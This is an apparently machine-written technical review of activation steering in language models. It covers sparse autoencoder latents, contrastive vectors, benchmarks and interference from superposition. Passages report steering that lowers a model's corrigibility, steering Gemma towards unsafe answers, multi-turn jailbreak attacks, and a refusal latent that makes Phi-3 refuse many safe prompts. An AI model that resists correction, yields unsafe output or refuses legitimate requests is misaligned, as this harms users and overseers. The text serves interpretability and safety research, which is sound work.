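# Finding units of knowledge in language models that can be steered one at a time

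## What it means to steer one piece of knowledge

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Steering means changing its output by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights (the parameters set by training). Researchers have steered models to refuse harmful requests more often, to flatter users less and to bring up weddings in unrelated conversations. These edits often have the intended effect, but they tend to have other effects too. This raises the question of whether a model contains units of knowledge separate enough that someone could change one without affecting the rest. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) called such units "atomic knowledge components" and argued that the difficulty of locating them had limited one promising family of steering methods to toy tasks.

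### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

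Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in between as a running sum. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original numbers plus the output of every layer so far. They call this vector the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written here as $\mathbf{h}$. Its length $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

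The additive design makes steering easy. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at a middle layer, later layers process it exactly as they would an earlier layer's output, and it stays in the stream until some layer cancels it. Reading the stream is much harder. If a researcher rotated the whole space and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no particular reason for any single number in the stream's vector to mean anything.

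### Features as directions

Most work on steering assumes that meaning lies along directions in this space instead. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the text or task that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or mentioning a bridge. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the assumption its usual form: each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present,

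$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i x_i \mathbf{w}_i ,$$

where $x_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The best-known evidence comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an argument from efficiency. Layers spend most of their computation multiplying by matrices, and a matrix can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

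Researchers dispute how far the assumption holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong version, in which every feature is a clean and freely scalable direction, as almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that many human-readable features follow a direction well enough over a useful range. Researchers also disagree about what the assumption states. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the claim that each feature occupies a one-dimensional direction from the claim that representations only add and scale. The same paper shows that circular arrangements can arise when a network compresses one-dimensional features, so the circle in which models arrange the months of the year does not necessarily contradict the first claim.

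The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and provisionally kept the one that defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. As a result, nobody has a list of a model's true features against which to check a proposed unit for steering.

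Language models probably contain a great many features. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a network uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap does the network little harm. But it makes editing a single feature harder, because a push along one direction is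 also a small push along its neighbours.

Superposition would also explain why individual neurons (single units inside an MLP layer) are poorly suited to steering one piece of knowledge at a time. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a layer has more features to store than it has neurons, some features must share neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Then one can try to recover the list from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

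$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{h}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Each of the $M$ learned units is a latent. Latent $j$ has an activation strength $z_j$, which varies from token to token, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ that stays fixed after training. All the decoder directions together make up the SAE's dictionary, and $M$ is the dictionary's width. Training adjusts the matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

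$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{h})\|_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one weighs against accuracy.

This version of the loss comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's open collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The SAEs range in width from about 16,000 to about a million latents. Their function $\sigma$, called JumpReLU, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise returns zero. Earlier SAEs penalised the total strength of the latents instead of the number that are active, which is known to make the strengths too small. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's follow-up collection covers the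 whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from a few latents, and its loss has no term for whether those latents are meaningful. People name the latents afterwards, usually by looking at the passages that activate each one most. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for what the model itself is supposed to represent, while earlier papers used "feature" for both. A large part of the open question is whether latents match features.

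Steering a latent uses its decoder direction rather than its encoder weights. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain that the encoder has to detect something amid other signals, so its weights may partly reflect those signals, while the decoder direction is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation.

### Adding a vector and clamping a latent

The simplest intervention adds a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream at some layer, multiplied by a steering coefficient $\alpha$:

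$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The vector can be a latent's decoder direction, or it can come from somewhere else entirely.

With an SAE one can also clamp a latent, which means holding its strength at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. The obvious way to do this would be to run the activation through the SAE, change one number, and hand the rebuilt activation back to the model. But SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024, and could guarantee only that the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Swapping in such a reconstruction would disturb the model before anyone had steered anything. Their procedure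 therefore sets the error aside and puts it back at the end. For latent $k$, in steps:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$$

$$z'_k = c, \qquad z'_j = z_j(\mathbf{h}) \ \text{ for } j \neq k$$

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}' + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{e}$$

Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \bigl(c - z_k(\mathbf{h})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_k .$$

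Clamping is a form of vector addition in which the coefficient varies by token. The edit adds the full $c\,\mathbf{d}_k$ if the latent is inactive, but if the latent is already active, the coefficient is only the difference between $c$ and its current value. Setting $c = 0$ removes the latent's contribution, which is called ablating the latent. The activation moves only along $\mathbf{d}_k$, but more than one feature may still change.

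Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on code that performs addition. They clamped it to five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

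Interesting results usually required clamping a latent to a value outside the range it reached on ordinary text. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues suspect that a concept normally activates several related latents together, so a clamp on just one has to be stronger than normal to make up for the others. If they are right, a single latent will often represent only part of what a person would call a concept.

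### Vectors from contrasting examples

A model can be steered without an SAE. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, over 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

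A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over many pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-option question $q_i$, once followed by the answer letter that shows the behaviour ($a_i^+$) and once by the letter that shows its opposite ($a_i^-$). The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer letter, for one chosen layer:

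$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\mathbf{h}(q_i, a_i^+) - \mathbf{h}(q_i, a_i^-)\bigr]$$

Panickssery and colleagues then add a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ at every token after the user's prompt. They tried this on seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model praised the plan when they added the sycophancy vector and advised against it when they subtracted the vector.

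Results on held-out multiple-choice questions varied more than that example suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector to the same model was meant to raise the probability of the sycophantic answer but slightly lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form writing worse.

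The method is still in use. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) audits essentially the same formula, using random vectors of equal length as a control to separate the effect of a particular direction from the effect of adding any vector of that length.

Averaging removes whatever varies randomly between the pairs but keeps any consistent difference, intended or not. If the sycophantic answers in a dataset also happen to be the cheerful ones, the vector will partly represent cheerfulness. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a difference vector stays coupled with knowledge outside the target, which is why they use SAEs instead.

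An early comparison favoured latents, but the evidence is weak. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which clamping a latent had worked and built difference vectors from one or two examples each. The vectors steered about as well as the latents in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. Choosing cases where latents had already worked biased the comparison in their favour, and the researchers expected that difference vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

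### Three demands on a separately steerable unit

A unit of knowledge that someone could steer by itself has to meet three demands:

1. A person who names a concept in advance can find the unit for it.
2. Changing the unit produces that concept in the model's output.
3. Nothing else changes.

A difference vector meets the first demand almost by construction, because whoever writes the contrasting examples has already chosen the concept. Latents, however, come in the thousands or millions without labels, and there may be none for the concept someone wants to steer. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that Claude 3 Sonnet had orders of magnitude more features than their 34 million latents.

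On the second demand, they distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the concept is reliably present in the text whenever the latent is active. The second is that raising or lowering the latent's activation changes the output to match. Establishing the second claim requires an intervention. Collecting the passages that activate the latent is not enough, because a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model.

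The third requirement is isolation, which researchers can test only on a sample of the model's other behavior. Turner and colleagues ran their steered model on a general-knowledge test of nearly 30,000 sentences. Panickssery and colleagues used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Wang and colleagues used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Tests like these would detect broad damage to the model, but an edit that made it safer and also noticeably curter could pass all of them.

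Wang and colleagues propose SAE latents as the units to steer and call them atoms. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, selects latents by comparing how active they are on contrasting answers. In a footnote, they say that atoms are the smallest units their paper operates on but, despite the name, "may not be the minimal operable units" in a language model. They leave that question to future research.

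## Why early steering with sparse autoencoders stayed on small tasks

Wang and colleagues argued that earlier SAE steering stayed on "toy tasks" because atomic knowledge components were hard to locate. Their examples were entity recognition, changing verb tense and concept identification. They contrasted these with open-ended generation, in which a model writes freely and the researcher might want all of its text to be safe. Their description of the earlier papers is only partly right. Their explanation is also incomplete, because in at least one larger experiment from 2024 the researchers found an effective latent with a single prompt and then ran into a different problem.

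Wang and colleagues do not define "toy". A task could reasonably count as toy if researchers can score it without reading what the steered model writes, for example by comparing two probabilities or searching for a stock phrase. On such a task, a method can score well while damaging the model in ways the score does not measure.

### The papers behind the charge

The charge fits best where Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. (Wang and colleagues first describe this as verb tense, but the property was number.) The model was Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. Each example was a pair of sentence openings that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score was the difference in log probability between the two possible verbs:

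$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

Marks and colleagues estimated how $m$ would change if a latent took the value it has on the other sentence of the pair, and kept the latents with the largest effects. They then replaced everything else with average values to see how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 units, counting both latents and the SAEs' error terms, accounted for most of it, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison is somewhat unfair because each error term contains everything an SAE failed to capture at that point. Still, removing a few of the selected units destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms left in place. It is fair to call this a toy task, since the model never wrote a steered sentence and the purpose was to explain a mechanism rather than to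 control anything.

A second experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses as training examples. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and mostly did. On a balanced set of biographies, its output matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent. The researchers then applied a technique they call SHIFT. They identified 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's decisions, inspected each by hand, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance.

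This is closer to isolation than anything in the agreement task, because the edit removed one kind of information and left another usable. But *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the biographies are too simple to validate the technique, since latents tied to specific tokens could produce the same result. A few words such as "she" and "his" reveal gender in most biographies, so an SAE that had learned those words but no general concept of gender might do just as well.

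Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that track whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and tested Gemma 2 models on facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each latent $j$ and each type of entity $t$, they computed how much more often the latent was active on unknown entities than on known ones, at the last token of the name:

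$$s_j^{t} = f_j^{\text{unknown},\,t} - f_j^{\text{known},\,t}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of entities on which the latent is active. After excluding latents that were often active on random text, they found each remaining latent's lowest $s_j^{t}$ across the four types and chose the latent for which this value was highest. The chosen latent is active on names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same search with the signs reversed gave a latent for known entities.

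They steered by adding the latent's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question, with a large coefficient, around twice the length of the residual stream vector. They then asked 100 questions about unknown entities and searched the answers for typical refusals, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Turning up the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question. The known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

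The "entity recognition" latent is named for what it responds to, but steering it changed whether a chat model admitted ignorance or made something up. This is a practical problem in deployed systems, and, strikingly, latents from SAEs trained on the base model controlled it in the chat model. The term "toy" fits only the scoring, which counted refusal phrases on questions of one format and did not measure what else the edit did.

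Wang and colleagues also mistakenly cite *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) as an example of entity recognition. Chalnev and colleagues steered free text, aiming to make the base version of Gemma 2 2B write about one of nine subjects or moods, including London, weddings, anger and conspiracies. They gave the model the opening "I think", added a vector at every token, and sampled 256 continuations of 32 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for whether they met the aim and for coherence. The final score was the product of the two ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

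Chalnev and colleagues found that plain SAE steering did badly. Steering with the decoder direction of a relevant latent, at the best coefficient for each task, scored 0.129 on average. Vectors from contrasting prompts averaged 0.217, and vectors they built from measurements of what steering does to the output averaged 0.360. A score near 1 was never realistic, because coherence was only 0.64 without any steering. Latents beat contrasting prompts for weddings and praise, but the London latent scored 0.006, and even large coefficients did not get the model to mention the city. The test was modest, using only 32 tokens from a small base model, but it did involve open-ended generation, so researchers had tried this before 2025 and found that single latents usually failed.

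The label "concept identification" also does not fit *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (2025). Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues used pairs of contrasting prompts to pick out latents for particular behaviours in Gemma 2 models, then strengthened or suppressed those behaviours. They reported that this gave finer control, and found that larger SAEs gave steering vectors that mixed fewer concepts. Wang and colleagues have the same goal, and their method also begins with contrasting examples.

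### Why the small tasks were tractable

In the agreement and entity experiments, much of the effort to find the right latents went into building the data. "The teacher" and "The teachers" differ only in their ending, so a latent that takes different values on the two is very probably related to grammatical number. Ferrando and colleagues could not match their names so closely, but they required a latent to separate known from unknown entities in all four entity types, which rules out latents that merely respond to basketball or song titles. Such pairs are much harder to build for a quality like safety, because safe and unsafe answers to the same question usually also differ in length, tone, vocabulary and subject.

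One-token answers help in another way, because they make it cheap to test every latent. The score $m$ is a smooth function of the activations, so its gradient gives an estimate of what would happen if latent $j$ took the value $z_j^{\text{pair}}$ that it has on the other sentence:

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\,\bigl(z_j^{\text{pair}} - z_j\bigr)$$

Running the model on both sentences and computing gradients once gives this estimate for all latents together. Marks and colleagues found that this linear approximation underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. This is practical in a model as small as Pythia-70M.

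There is no such shortcut for free text. To learn how a latent affects a model's writing, someone has to steer with it, sample text and evaluate it. Chalnev and colleagues did this for all 16,384 latents of one SAE, sampling 896 continuations for each. That came to almost 15 million continuations for a single layer of a small model, and they measured the results with the SAE itself instead of having anyone read them.

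In the small tasks, researchers also know in advance what a successful output looks like. After "The teachers", the model should produce "are" rather than "is". Steering toward a concept such as London is harder to check, because a passage can be about London without containing the word, or contain the word while being about something else. Politeness and caution have no characteristic words at all. Researchers therefore need the text rated, usually by another language model, and those ratings are noisier than the difference between the probabilities of "are" and "is".

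Finally, an edit has more chances to do harm in open-ended text. Ferrando and colleagues edited only a few tokens near the end of the question. Researchers who steer open-ended text usually add the vector at every token, and each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next. A distortion too small to change the choice between "is" and "are" can therefore build up over a paragraph.

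An evaluation that counts only unsafe answers can make a broken model look safe, as experiments by Wang and colleagues show. They steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B towards unsafe answers using increasingly negative coefficients. At first, the defence rate (the share of attacks that failed to get an unsafe answer) fell as intended. Beyond a coefficient of about −8, it went back up to 100 percent because the model was repeating harmless tokens. Its fluency score had dropped below 3, compared with 5.39 without steering. Large positive coefficients also produced a perfect defence rate and a sharp drop in fluency.

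### Two larger tests in 2024

Two groups had tried steering single latents on larger tasks before Wang and colleagues published. The two groups' models and SAEs are now old, but the results are useful for testing the idea that finding the right unit was the main obstacle.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers varied the steering coefficient from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and the medical benchmark PubMedQA. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was about the same for all 29 latents.

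Within this range, steering often had the expected effect. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from one end of the range to the other increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent. But it also increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percent, while a latent that was supposed to be about immigration increased it by only 4 percent. On BBQ, a question-answering test of social biases, a latent that was active on discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent, so the off-target effect was larger than the effect on gender bias. It is also unclear whether a higher gender bias score was the intended effect, because a label that gives only a latent's topic doesn't show whether turning the latent up will make the model more or less biased.

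Two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, gave better results, lowering bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. The multiple-perspectives latent did this without reducing accuracy on the test. At a coefficient of 5, it reduced the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent. Such a broad effect is useful for making a model less biased in general, but not for changing one attitude while leaving the rest alone.

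The study used a larger model and broader subject matter than its predecessors, but it expanded less on what the model was asked to produce. Nearly all the measurements came from multiple-choice questions, which the researchers list as a limitation. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have distorted its understanding of the question. In a small side experiment, ordinary prompts changed the model's answers about as strongly and as selectively as steering did.

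*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on conversations, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already been through extensive safety training. Wang and colleagues list the paper among work that "mainly" concerns toy tasks. This is odd, because the paper is about making a chat model refuse harmful requests, and the main experiments by Wang and colleagues are on almost the same problem.

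Finding a latent for refusal took little effort. O'Brien and colleagues gave the model one typical harmful request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and collected the latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Fewer than 100 of the SAE's 24,576 latents qualified. They clamped candidates to a high value and checked the effect on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as fiction or role-play. For the main experiments, they chose the latent that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts. They also had GPT-4o hold conversations of up to ten turns with the model, starting with innocent questions and working towards a harmful one.

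| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

The latent controlled refusal, and its effect carried over from one request about a Molotov cocktail to many other kinds of harm. But clamping it to 10 also raised refusals of safe prompts by about 35 percentage points, slightly more than it raised refusals of unsafe ones.

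The losses on the other benchmarks are harder to explain. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, gives a model little reason to refuse, and so does school mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers. The model was answering incorrectly, and on MMLU it chose option C disproportionately often. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction cannot be the cause either, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back in after each edit.

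They then repeated the test with a latent that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety. Accuracy could fall even further than it had with the refusal latent. In one answer, the model attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing, who died 30 years before the comic appeared. The damage therefore seems more likely to come from this way of steering in general than from a conflict between safety and ability.

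This counts against the view that locating units was the whole difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues had a latent that produced the intended behaviour, but they could not change that behaviour in isolation. A defender of Wang and colleagues could answer that it was the wrong unit, because the SAE was small and a larger one might have split refusal into finer latents, some of them specific to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues raise that possibility and also suggest that refusal might need several latents at moderate strength instead of one at high strength, but their experiment does not settle the matter.

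### AxBench

By the end of 2024, researchers were comparing steering methods on different models, with different concepts and scores. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test. Each of its steering tasks uses 500 concepts taken from existing labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. The steered model has to follow ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. If the concept were bridges and the instruction asked for a pasta recipe, a good answer would be a usable recipe that also brought in bridges.

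A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept is present ($c$), whether the answer follows the instruction ($r$) and whether the text is fluent ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{r} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer full of bridges that ignored the request for a recipe would score 0, though an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This matters because increasing the steering coefficient makes the concept more prominent but lowers the other two ratings. A method therefore scores well only if all three ratings are acceptable at some coefficient.

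For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the original scores, out of a possible 2, were as follows.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting means asking the model in words to include the concept. It doesn't involve a particular layer, but it has two scores because each layer's SAE supplies its own list of concepts. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of additional weights, and difference of means steers with a vector from contrasting examples. The SAE latents scored lowest at both layers, with less than a fifth of the score for prompting. Difference of means scored barely higher at layer 31, so part of the problem there may be steering late in the model rather than using SAEs.

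The comparison also depends on the latents' labels. LoRA and the difference of means both learn from examples of the concept, while the SAE method relies on the latent's existing label. If that label is wrong, the latent gets a low score for a concept it never represented, and Wu and colleagues had doubts about the labels. In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen brought SAE scores close to LoRA's by using supervision to select and label the latents, which suggests that much of the original gap came from steering with the wrong latents. That supports the explanation Wang and colleagues gave, at least for producing a concept on request. It is less useful for judging whether a concept can be steered without affecting others, because AxBench checks that the steered model still follows instructions and writes fluently, but not whether steering towards one concept has changed what the model says about others.

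## How overlapping directions make one edit change several things

In the 2024 experiments, steering a latent for gender bias also raised age bias, and steering a latent for refusal lowered scores in school mathematics. Such side effects arise partly because directions in superposition overlap, so pushing along one also pushes along its neighbours. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that superposition occurs in neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

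### The arithmetic of interference

Take two features with unit directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$. A simple measure of how strongly feature 2 is present in an activation is its reading, the dot product $\mathbf{d}_2 \cdot \mathbf{h}$. If someone adds $\alpha\mathbf{d}_1$ to the activation, the reading of feature 2 becomes

$$\mathbf{d}_2 \cdot (\mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{d}_1) = \mathbf{d}_2 \cdot \mathbf{h} + \alpha \cos\theta ,$$

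where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 along the first direction raises the second feature's reading by 3. With a cosine of −0.3, it lowers the reading by 3. The reading stays the same only if the directions are perpendicular.

A dictionary contains thousands of directions, so small overlaps can add up. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for it have 16,384 latents. If that many directions pointed at random, the cosine between any two would typically be about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$ in size, positive or negative. For any one direction $i$, the squared cosines with all the others would sum to about

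$$\sum_{j \neq i} \cos^2\theta_{ij} \approx \frac{16{,}383}{3{,}584} \approx 4.6 .$$

Adding 10 along direction $i$ would change a typical unrelated reading by only 0.17. But the combined unintended change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) would be $10\sqrt{4.6} \approx 21$, about twice the intended change.

Better training cannot remove this interference. For $M$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all the others must sum to at least $M/d - 1$ on average, which is 3.6 here. Some directions in an SAE can overlap much less than that, but only if others overlap more.

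A network can tolerate a lot of weak interference if small readings have no effect, as when a JumpReLU latent outputs zero for values below its threshold. But interference grows with the steering coefficient, and the thresholds don't. Suppose, for illustration, that every unrelated feature starts at zero and begins to affect the model once its reading passes 1. In the random dictionary, a coefficient of 10 would push none of the other 16,383 readings past 1. A coefficient of 20 would push about 20 of them past 1, and a coefficient of 50 would push about 1,900.

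Real thresholds vary, but the calculation fits what Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, where accuracy on general tests held up for small coefficients and then fell steeply. Random interference would also help explain why the usable range was about the same for all 29 latents, because it depends on the size of a push and hardly at all on its direction.

Large coefficients cause a second problem, even without any overlap. Suppose a steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and twice as long, roughly the strength that Ferrando and colleagues used. The steered activation is then $\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 2.2$ times as long as the original. Layers in most transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before processing it, so everything else in the activation shrinks to less than half its former strength. Some researchers therefore rotate the activation towards the steering direction,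 which keeps its length fixed. *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* credits this approach with better results on several benchmarks, but notes that its proponents did not adequately test whether the fixed length is the reason.

### Why real dictionaries are more crowded

The directions in a trained dictionary overlap more than random directions would. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between 75 refusal-related latents and their neighbours in a 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. On average, a latent had a cosine of 0.40 with its nearest neighbour and a mean cosine of 0.21 with its 50 nearest neighbours. In a random dictionary of the same size, those figures would be about 0.07 and 0.05. A push of 10 along one of these latents therefore moves the reading of its nearest neighbour by about 4, compared with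 about 0.7 in a random dictionary.

Other dictionaries also contain groups of related directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped the decoder directions of published SAEs by similarity and counted how many dimensions each group needed to capture 80 percent of its variance. The median group had 2.18 times as many latents as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral 7B, so the latents in such a group cannot all be changed independently.

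Because features in a real dictionary cluster, much of the interference from an edit falls on a few neighbours, which often represent related things. In a random dictionary, it would be spread thinly over thousands of unrelated features. Clustering may be why steering with Anthropic's latent for anti-abortion views also increased anti-immigration answers. General exams such as MMLU are especially likely to miss such side effects.

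A wider dictionary can give separate concepts their own directions, but it can also add near-duplicate latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared 22 latents, each selected to detect words that begin with particular letters, such as "a" or "ac". Their median cosine was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Khan and colleagues found that the average cosine between a refusal-related latent and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.39 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents to 0.55 in one of 65,536.

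Vectors built from contrasting examples overlap too. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone. Using those vectors to make a model more concise would also push it away from an expert tone.

### Crowding and the strength an edit needs

If pushing along one latent also moves its neighbours, the neighbours might help produce the intended behaviour. Khan and colleagues tested this by checking whether crowding around a latent predicts how hard someone must push it. They measured crowding by the latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour and by its mean cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours. Both measures use only the decoder's weights, so computing them doesn't require running the model.

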